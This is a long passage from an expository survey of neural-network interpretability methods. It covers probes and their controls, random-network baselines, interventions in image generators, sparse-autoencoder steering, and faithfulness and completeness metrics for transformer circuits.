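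Removing something from a model shows only whether the model can manage without it, since another route to the answer may take over. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran the graph task on one prompt while substituting the latent thoughts from another. This recovered none of the other prompt's answer. But some answers changed when they amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the answer was most sensitive, by factors of up to 100. In the Coconut and pause-token models, this changed answers more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that models can use latent thoughts to varying degrees. That may be right, but activations so far outside their normal range are weak evidence about how the model normally reaches its answers.

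Latent tokens can also lack the information needed to answer a question. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Monet, a model that produces latent tokens while answering questions about images. They replaced every latent token with the same fixed vector, and accuracy on three benchmarks changed by +0.5, −1.0 and −0.7 percentage points. When Monet had to answer new questions from its latent tokens instead of the image, it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question.

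### A probe for truth

A probe can also find something the model uses but mislead people about the details. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took an existing probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and measured how often an ablation switched its answer between "True" and "False".

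They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the probe's weights are $w$, then the probe's score is roughly

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The value $w \cdot d_i$ measures how strongly a feature lines up with the probe, but it ignores the feature's activation, $f_i$. A feature with a large $w \cdot d_i$ can hardly ever be active, so this ranking alone doesn't show which features the probe has found. When the researchers also ranked features by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one, only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

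Removing the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction did affect them. Removing the 16 features best aligned with it switched only about 6%. A different set of 16, chosen by both alignment and activity, switched 17.6%, and 16 random features switched less than 1%. The best-aligned features shifted the probe's score more than three times as much as the features that ranked highly on both lists, but switched only half as many answers. The probe was therefore good evidence about the direction, but poor evidence about which parts of it affected the answers.

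Even the label "truth" was imprecise. In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 of the features that ranked highly on both lists switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell slightly. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so the percentages may not hold for others.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is itself a model that learns, so it may have learned some of what researchers credit to the network. For example, a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the network had computed about the sentence.

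Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabel the dataset to match, and train the same kind of probe on it. Then compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that predicts nonsense labels almost as well as real ones is probably memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech did worse on nonsense labels than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy on real ones, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

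This check has a weakness, because a high score on the control task may partly reflect the network and not only the probe. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. If the activations identify a word, a probe can use them to look up that word's label.

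A good control therefore has to target the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching worked more often with states from early positions in the chain than from late ones, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

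### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions. They had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the study of neural networks has a similar problem. Many methods return plausible explanations even for an untrained network with random weights.

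Their remedy is to run the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network as well. If the real network scores $T_{\text{obs}}$ and copy $b$ scores $T_b$, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often a random network would do as well. With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is about 0.01.

In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors for their names alone, before any layer had processed them. After the vectors passed through random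 layers, a probe could still explain about 38%. Probes explained more after the trained layers than after the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer.

The layers that failed may still contain the information. The words of a review reveal a lot about its sentiment, and random layers scramble them without destroying that information. But a probe's score on the layers that failed is no evidence that they have learned to compute sentiment. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses, and that seems sensible. They also consider beating a random baseline a weak test, since several incompatible explanations can pass it (the problem of identifiability).

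Sparse autoencoders need the same check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which words in a text had activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

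The random networks' features, however, mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. An autoencoder can describe a random network accurately because even random layers pass on the structure of the text. An average score for how readable the features are therefore doesn't measure learning. The problem may be smaller outside language. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

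### A chip with known workings

With most networks, nobody can check an explanation against the truth. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level from the transistors up. They simulated the chip running three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated its transistors much as neuroscientists treat neurons.

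The methods found many patterns. For example, the activity of some transistors correlated with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function had little to do with brightness. Such correlations would not reveal the chip's actual organisation, in which a few general operations run whatever program is in memory.

Jonas and Kording also intervened on the chip by removing transistors one at a time, and found some whose loss stopped only one game. These transistors carried out simple operations, such as addition, that happened to be essential to that game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them was specifically a Donkey Kong transistor. The claim that removing them stops Donkey Kong was true and on the second rung of the ladder, but it was a poor explanation of how the chip runs the game.

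### What probes are good for

A probe may be enough if the aim is to detect something. For example, a monitor that flags invented words in a transcript can be useful even if its signal is only a by-product of the error. But the by-product may stop accompanying the error when conditions change, so the monitor needs retesting on new kinds of input.

Probes also take little compute, so they are useful for deciding where to intervene. The truth probe identified a direction that mattered, and researchers used probes for scene depth to find something to manipulate in the image generator Stable Diffusion. After an intervention, probes can check whether it removed the intended information and left the rest alone, as Harding's test of use requires. Probes can also help explain an effect. Patching alone showed that the middle-layer object tokens influenced the count, and probes showed that those tokens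 held only a vague version of it.

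## What does changing the latent code prove about what drives the output?

When a generator paints a tree or any other visible object, the activations at any layer are in principle enough to predict that it will appear, because the later layers compute the whole picture from them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) started from this observation in *GAN Dissection*. They asked whether a small group of units is responsible for the trees, and tried to find out by forcing units off and on. This moves the question to intervention, the second rung of Pearl's ladder.

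### Forcing units off and on

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, which were among the most realistic image generators of the time, trained on photographs of churches, kitchens, conference rooms and other scenes. Each unit in these generators has a small map of activations, one for each region of the picture. The team enlarged a unit's map to the size of the picture, marked the places where the activation exceeded a threshold, and compared them with the places that a separate image-recognition network had labelled as, for example, "tree". The score was the overlap divided by the combined area, over many pictures:

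$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\text{active area} \cap \text{tree area}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|\text{active area} \cup \text{tree area}|}$$

A score of 1 means the two areas always coincide, and 0 means they never overlap. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

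A match is only an association, so the team then intervened. To turn off a set of units $U$, they set its activations to zero. To turn it on, they set the activations to a constant, the average for places where the object appears. They measured the average causal effect of the units on an object $c$ as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is the picture with the units forced on at location $P$, $x_a$ is the picture with them forced off there, and $s_c$ records whether the recognition network finds the object at that location. They also divided by how common the object normally is, so that they could compare doors with sky. Testing every possible set of units would have taken far too long. They gave each unit a dial between 0 and 1, used gradients to find the settings with the largest effect, and kept the 20 units with the highest settings.

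In a generator of conference rooms, turning off 20 units removed most of the people, and turning off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. When the same was done for tables and chairs, they became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables were from conference rooms, and in some scenes a painting appeared where a window had been. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always has one. That is plausible, but chairs might also be hard to remove because the generator spreads them over many more than 20 units, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

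Inserting objects had even more uneven results. The team activated the same 20 door units, with the same values, at different points in pictures of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, most readily where there was already a window, and their size, angle and style suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The edit's effect on later layers grew until the twelfth layer and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, but Bau and colleagues could not explain how the later layers suppressed the unsuitable doors. The claim that these units make doors is therefore true near a wall, but it does not explain why the result depends on the wall.

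They also compared turning off selected units with turning off random ones, a check that many later studies omit. People looked through the units and flagged 20 that seemed to cause visible flaws. Turning these off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The improvement therefore depended on which units were turned off.

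### Moving objects in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion produces pictures with convincing perspective, although its early versions learned from flat images without depth information. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) investigated whether the model computes the layout of a scene internally. They generated images in 15 denoising steps, then used one network to outline the main object in each image and another to estimate depth. They trained linear probes to predict these outlines and depth estimates from the activations of Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers, which combine information from across the picture.

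At the last step, the predicted outlines scored 0.85 for overlap with the labels, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for the best randomised copy of the network. The depth probes had an average error of 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the randomised copy. Probes could also decode the layout early. In one example, a probe outlined the main object at the second step, when a person would have seen only noise and the labelling network found nothing. Probes did much worse on the autoencoder that turns the compact code into pixels, with a depth error of 0.84 even at the end. An explanation of the compact code alone would probably miss most of what the denoising network computes about depth.

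To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object. They shifted its outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. Then they changed the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline $d'$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(p(h), d')}{\partial h}$$

Here $p$ is the probe, $L$ is its error and $\eta$ is the size of each small change. They used a slightly more elaborate version of this rule. They made these edits during the first five steps, kept the prompt and the starting noise the same, and let the model finish the picture.

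| | After the edit | If nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the shifted outline (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Error against the shifted depth map (lower is better) | 0.63 | 1.02 |

These are medians over about 1,850 edits of each kind. The right-hand column compares the original picture with the shifted target, so it shows how an edit with no effect would score. It doesn't show how a random edit of the same size would score, but a random edit is very unlikely to move a motorbike to a chosen spot, so the results are still good evidence that the activations affect the layout.

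Edits at later steps could not effectively move the object, even though the probes were most accurate by then. Probes can decode the object's position during most of the process, but the model seems to use these activations to set the position only near the beginning.

### Decoding an edit and encoding it again

Both of these studies needed other networks to judge what had changed in the picture. A variational autoencoder comes with an encoder that can do the job. In 2022, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues proposed a method based on this, called latent responses, in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*. It has three steps:

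1. Decode a latent code $z$ into an image and encode the image again.
2. Replace one number in the code, $z_j$, with a random value, and decode and encode the result in the same way.
3. Compare the two new codes, number by number.

If $R(z)$ is the code that comes back, the effect of dimension $j$ on dimension $k$ is

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,|R_k(z \text{ with } z_j \text{ replaced}) - R_k(z)|^2\,\right]$$

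If $M_{jj}$ is near 0, changing dimension $j$ makes no difference that the encoder can detect. If it is near 1, the encoder recovers the change almost perfectly. The off-diagonal entries show side effects on other dimensions.

Leeb and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on 3dshapes, a dataset of images that each show an object in a room. Latent dimensions 4 and 20 both helped predict the object's size. But when the team used the dataset's labels to choose edits that could change only size, dimension 20 had an effect of 0.99 and dimension 4 had an effect of 0.02. Dimension 4 mainly changed the object's shape. Changing dimension 20 also affected dimension 4 (0.17), but changing dimension 4 hardly affected dimension 20 (0.03), which would explain why dimension 4 was correlated with size. The team also found that two dimensions together set the colour of the floor, so a label on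 either one alone would have been incomplete.

The method uses the encoder to measure changes in the picture, so it misses any change that doesn't affect the encoder's output. It also works best when each dimension has its own meaning, as in small models trained on simple images.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

By 2026, researchers were doing similar experiments with single sparse-autoencoder features in diffusion models. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on activations from a model that generates faces. For each attribute, such as smiling, they learned a linear map from feature strengths to edits that added the attribute to the picture. They then picked the feature with the largest weights in this map and steered with that feature alone. To measure precision, they used classifiers for many attributes:

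$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{average change in the target attribute's score}}{\text{average change in the other attributes' scores}}$$

For smiling, the ratio was 4.465, and the next best editing method in the comparison reached 3.359. For large noses, the ratio was only 1.060, so the target's score changed barely more than the average unrelated attribute's. Each figure comes from just 32 images.

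In a separate test, a classifier that used the single best feature detected smiles with 67.1% accuracy, and one that used the best 16 reached 99.3%. But when He and colleagues steered with more than one feature, the edits became less precise and changed other things about the face.

The vector they add comes from the linear map, which they trained to produce smiles, rather than from the autoencoder's own direction for the feature. The experiment therefore shows that adding this vector can make the model produce a smile. It is weaker evidence that the feature contributes when the model produces a smile without the edit.

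Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*D-Scope*, 2026) used the autoencoder's own directions. They collected the image patches that activate each feature most strongly, then used a model that compares pictures with text to find the feature whose patches best matched a request such as "red dress". They added that feature's direction to the activations in the region of the dress. Subtracting the meaning of "dress" from the request before searching gave better results, because otherwise the search could return a feature for dresses of any colour.

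Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 requests and scored how much closer the edited region came to the description. The best single features achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a reference edit, which they computed by also generating the desired picture and taking the difference between the two pictures' activations. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they tried several strengths for each request and kept the one that scored best. Their main comparison also doesn't include a random direction with its strength chosen the same way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that choice. Edits that matched the description better did not consistently preserve more of the rest of the picture. They suggest that this is because they chose features by what activates them, while side effects depend on how the features' directions affect later layers.

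### Activations that the model never produces

Forcing a value into a network can create a state that no ordinary input would produce. In the 3dshapes model, replacing one number could move the code away from the region where the codes of real images lie. Even points on a straight line between two ordinary codes sometimes decoded to rooms with blurry, unrealistic shadows.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a short proof of why this matters. Let $F(h)$ be a model's output as a function of its activations at some layer. Suppose that somebody has recorded activations on many natural inputs, and let $V$ be the space that contains all the differences between them. Take any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$, pick one recorded activation $h_1$, and define a second function:

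$$F'(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

On every recorded activation, $\zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$ is zero, so $F$ and $F'$ give the same outputs. The effect of an edit $\Delta$ on $F'$ differs from its effect on $F$ by $\zeta \cdot \Delta$. If $\Delta$ points even partly outside $V$, this difference can be any number, depending on the choice of $\zeta$. Recorded activations therefore cannot determine the size or sign of such an edit's effect.

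$F$ and $F'$ behave identically on the natural inputs but respond differently to the edit, so the response to the edit partly reflects how the network would behave in states it doesn't normally enter. In the language models that Guo and colleagues tested, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$. However, each group of inputs in this calculation had at most eleven prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions. With more prompts, less of the edit would lie outside $V$.

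Patching uses a value that the model did produce, which seems safer, but researchers often patch only one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The resulting combination may never occur naturally.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how patching a direction can succeed for the wrong reason. A layer with three units is enough to illustrate the problem. The first unit, $p$, is $+1$ when the wall should be bright and $-1$ when it should be dark, but no later layer uses it. The second, $q$, is 0 on every natural input, although it would affect the wall if it ever changed. The third, $r$, always equals $p$ and is the one that normally sets the wall's brightness:

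$$h = (p, q, r), \qquad \text{wall} = r + 2q$$

Take an input with a dark wall, $h = (-1, 0, -1)$, and patch in the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input with a bright wall, $(1, 0, 1)$. The patch adds

$$\left(v \cdot (h_{\text{bright}} - h_{\text{dark}})\right)v = (1, 1, 0)$$

and the activations become $(0, 1, -1)$. The wall is now $-1 + 2 = +1$, exactly as bright as in the other picture. It looks as if $v$ represents brightness, but it leaves out $r$, the only unit that sets the brightness on natural inputs. The patch worked because $v$ combines $p$, which carries the information but has no effect, with $q$, which could have an effect but carries no information. Makelov and colleagues call $q$'s route to the output a dormant pathway. They found directions of this kind in GPT-2 models, both in a task that involves working out which person in a sentence receives something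 and in the recall of facts.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because reasonable explanations can also satisfy it, and that the cases in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions.

The first objection has some merit. Networks often spread a variable over many units, and later layers may use only some of them, so a good direction can include a part that has no effect. In the example, $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is such a direction, because it includes the useless $p$ but works through $r$. If we drop $p$ and patch again, the good direction still brightens the wall, but the misleading one does nothing because $q$ is 0 in both pictures. This test is harder in a real network, where the part with no effect may not separate as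 easily. Still, the example shows that a successful patch doesn't by itself identify the route the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method. They also present a case in which patching a direction gave a sound result, and in that case earlier work had already shown where in the network to look.

### Effects that a control also produces

A steering score means little without a comparison. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron. A model that tracks the probabilities of three possibilities could represent them as a point in a triangle, with each corner meaning certainty in one possibility. In one group, the corners seemed to correspond to text in the third, first and second person.

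Levinson steered the model towards each corner, and another language model judged whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The eight groups that qualified for this test scored between 0.118 and 0.419. Three control groups, made of random features that had passed the same geometric screening, scored between 0.150 and 0.358, although there was no reason to expect their corners to mean anything. Without these controls, one real group's score of 0.356 might have looked like a modest success.

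Only the group for grammatical person scored higher than every control. That alone is weak evidence, because one of the eight real groups would score highest about 73% of the time even if all eleven groups were equally meaningless. Levinson gives the result more weight because, near the corners, this group's position in the triangle also predicted the next word better than any single feature did, while the controls' positions did not.

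Levinson's controls test whether a particular grouping of features matters, while random directions of the same length test whether any change of that size would have a similar effect. The random units in *GAN Dissection* were a control of the second kind, which is easy to add to most experiments.

### Ranking features by association and by effect

As with the truth probe, the features most strongly associated with an output may not be the ones that affect it most. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical association hardly changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common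 the problem is.

For a more systematic test, they predicted the effect of an edit from the gradient of the output:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\right]$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall for 91–97% of the removals that had any effect, while probes were right for 17–35%. The probes scored below chance partly because they covered only the last token of the prompt. When a feature was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no effect, which counted as a mistake.

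Gradients unsurprisingly do better, since they directly measure the effect of a small intervention. But they are reliable only for fairly small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half its size for most features.

### Two audits of sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can measure how often a plausible feature fails an intervention by using a network whose variables are already known. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a tiny network that compresses 32 variables into 8 units and represents 22 of them well. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 variables to the feature with the closest direction. By the usual standard, a similarity of at least 0.90 counts as recovering the variable.

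In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 variables met this standard. But for 2 of them, both with a similarity above 0.9999, the matching feature was never active when the variable was present, so removing the feature had no effect. The same happened for 17 of the 22 variables in a deliberately poor autoencoder.

The second figure needs care because most of those 17 matches fell below the 0.90 standard. When Bal retrained both autoencoders under stricter computing conditions and counted only matches that met the standard, the result was 3 of 18 for the poor autoencoder and again 2 of 22 for the good one. In GPT-2 small, 7 of 83 concepts had a good match, and one of those 7 features was inactive when it should have been active. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real language models.

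The two failures in the good autoencoder happened because the network had stored pairs of variables as opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder used a single feature for each line. Since a feature's activation can't be negative, it responded to one variable in the pair and never to the other. Yet Bal could steer that other variable very well by forcing the feature to a negative value, which made the variable appear in the output with little effect on anything else.

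Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. They removed one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Depending on the type of autoencoder, between 1,167 and 7,715 features that helped the model recall which country a city is in were active in at least eight contexts. Far fewer features helped with tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, with only 4 or 5 per autoencoder for the simplest copying task.

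Few features of either kind had one consistent effect. Features for facts more often had effects that varied along a small number of directions, while the effects of features for copying and similar tasks were mostly scattered. A copying feature can still be reliable if its effects are scattered. If it helps to copy whatever word is needed, removing it should lower the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of some other word in the next. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without being a stable direction for steering. For a copying feature, the description "helps to copy the earlier word" might be right even though "makes the model say *enlarged*" would fail.

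### What removal and insertion each establish

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for an effect, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. For example, two generators might each have two components, $a$ and $b$, that can be on (1) or off (0). In the first generator, a face smiles if either component is on, and in the second, it smiles only if both are.

| Test | Either is enough: $\max(a, b)$ | Both needed: $\min(a, b)$ |
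|---|---|---|
| Both are on; turn $a$ off | Still smiles | Stops smiling |
| Both are off; turn $a$ on | Starts smiling | Still doesn't smile |

In the first generator, $a$ is sufficient but not necessary, so someone who only removed components would conclude that $a$ doesn't matter. In the second, $a$ is necessary but not sufficient, so someone who only added components would conclude the same.

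Both results hold only for the conditions of the test. Activating the door units produced a door on a wall but not in the sky. If removing a component has no effect, the model may still use it in normal operation, because a backup can take over when it is removed. If removing it changes the output, the model was probably using it on those inputs, though setting a unit to zero can be unnatural if the unit is never normally zero. Changing the output by adding a component is weaker evidence that the model normally uses it, as Bal's features and the dormant pathway both show. The strongest evidence comes from combining the two tests, keeping activations within their usual range, and including a control.

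Even a feature that passes all of these tests may be a small part of the story. Suppose the width of a smile depends on two independent quantities that vary equally:

$$s = c + 3r$$

Increasing $c$ by 1 widens the smile by exactly 1 on every face, with no side effects. Yet $c$ accounts for only a tenth of the variation in smiles, because $r$ has three times the effect and variance scales with the square of the effect. Researchers who had found $c$ first could repeat the experiment thousands of times without discovering that $r$ exists, because the smile widens by the same amount whatever the value of $r$.

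To test whether $c$ is enough to explain the smile, they would have to hold $c$ fixed, vary everything else, and check whether the smile changes. None of the single-feature experiments above does this. For example, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe what each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator responded to, and at least half of the answers agreed for only 201 units. Forcing a sofa unit on and off doesn't show what the 311 units without an agreed description contribute to the picture.

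## How can a whole explanation be tested, beyond single features?

Explaining a whole behaviour means claiming both that certain parts of a network work as described and that the rest don't matter. Experiments on single features test only the first claim.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John got to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model gives it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. The paper traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name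 to the output.

They measured performance by $F$, the average margin by which the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's. For the whole model $M$, the margin was 3.56. To run the circuit $C$ on its own, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell to 3.10, 87% of the original. A circuit is faithful in this sense if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The network's other main components, its MLP layers, kept running as usual, so the explanation doesn't cover what they contribute.

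Then Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, and performance dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which normally did little or none of this work, had taken over. A circuit without these backup heads could therefore be faithful and still leave out part of how the model performs the task.

The earlier generator that smiles if either of two units is on shows the problem more simply. Here both units, $u_1$ and $u_2$, equal 1 when the code calls for a smile and 0 when it doesn't, and the width of the smile is

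$$y = \max(u_1, u_2)$$

Suppose an explanation includes only $u_1$. Let $F$ be the average width for smiling codes minus the average for neutral ones. We remove a unit by setting it to zero. With $u_2$ removed, $F$ is still 1, so the explanation is faithful. If we instead remove $u_1$ from both the explanation and the full model, the explanation is empty and gives $F = 0$, but the model still produces smiles because of $u_2$, so its $F$ is 1.

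Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a general criterion. A circuit is complete if, for every set of parts $K$ inside it, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". In the generator, the score for $K = \{u_1\}$ is $|0 - 1| = 1$, as bad as it can be.

Their criterion for minimality also allows for redundancy. For each part $v$ of the circuit, there must be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ makes a large difference once $K$ has gone:

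$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Suppose an explanation names both units. Removing $u_1$ when $u_2$ has already been removed takes $F$ from 1 to 0, so $u_1$ belongs in the explanation even though removing it alone changes nothing. The same argument applies to $u_2$.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and found only small gaps between circuit and model. They then searched for larger gaps by adding one part at a time to $K$, and found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original margin, about the same share that the intact circuit had reproduced. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what their heads had in common.

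A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, which missed by 0.46. Tests on random subsets soon showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Every part of the 26-head circuit passed the minimality test, but the threshold was only 1% of the original margin. Circuits can also contain many unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

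How much a high incompleteness score matters depends on what the explanation is for. Under the earlier working definition of completeness, an omitted part counts only if its normal variation makes a difference. A backup head that does nothing until other heads fail would not count, yet Wang's criterion requires the explanation to include it. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about the backups, but they may not matter for understanding how the model normally picks "Mary".

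### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The one-unit explanation of the smile looked faithful because we removed $u_2$ by setting it to zero. Suppose half of all codes produce a smile and we replace $u_2$ with its average, 0.5. Those codes still give a width of 1, but neutral codes now give $\max(0, 0.5) = 0.5$, so $F$ falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the explanation and the generator haven't changed.

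Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this happens with real circuits. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network (for example, into heads or neurons);
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them;
- what value to put in;
- which word positions to change;
- whether to break a working run or repair a broken one;
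- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. When they retested the indirect-object circuit, its score ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on the method. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, presumably because something outside the circuit normally weakens that preference. The method that best matches Wang's hypothesis, ablating connections at the word positions specified by the circuit, gave a median well over 100%.

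The score even depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives $2 / 2.05$, or about 98%. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75 + 1000)/2$, or about 538%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. Scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average doesn't mean that the circuit matches the model on most prompts.

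More than one kind of ablation can be valid, even when they give different circuits. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training. One of them calculates, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are "x". This calculation depends on the position, and one of the model's connections is useful only for carrying that information. Position 3 is the same in every text, so patching this connection with its value from another text does no harm, but setting it to zero destroys the information. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that used patching, but compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, so the methods seemed to fall short. Once Miller and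 colleagues made the ablations match, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

Choosing an ablation is much like choosing a contrast in Craver and Kaplan's account of explanation. Averaging over sentences about other people keeps the information that a name should come next, so it tests explanations of why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John". Zero ablation destroys that information too, so it also tests explanations of why the model answered with a name at all.

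Scores also depend on the inputs. Miller and colleagues found higher scores for sentences that mention John before Mary than for sentences with the reverse order. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in four automatically discovered circuits for this task, which all scored higher when the giver's name came first. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. These circuits contained only 5% of the model's connections and did badly even on the sentences used to find them, so they are weak evidence about how far a good circuit would generalise.

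Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected that repeating both names would cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. This result was good evidence for part of the explanation, although some heads also responded to the second "Mary" in a way that the circuit analysis had not covered.

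### Swapping intermediate results

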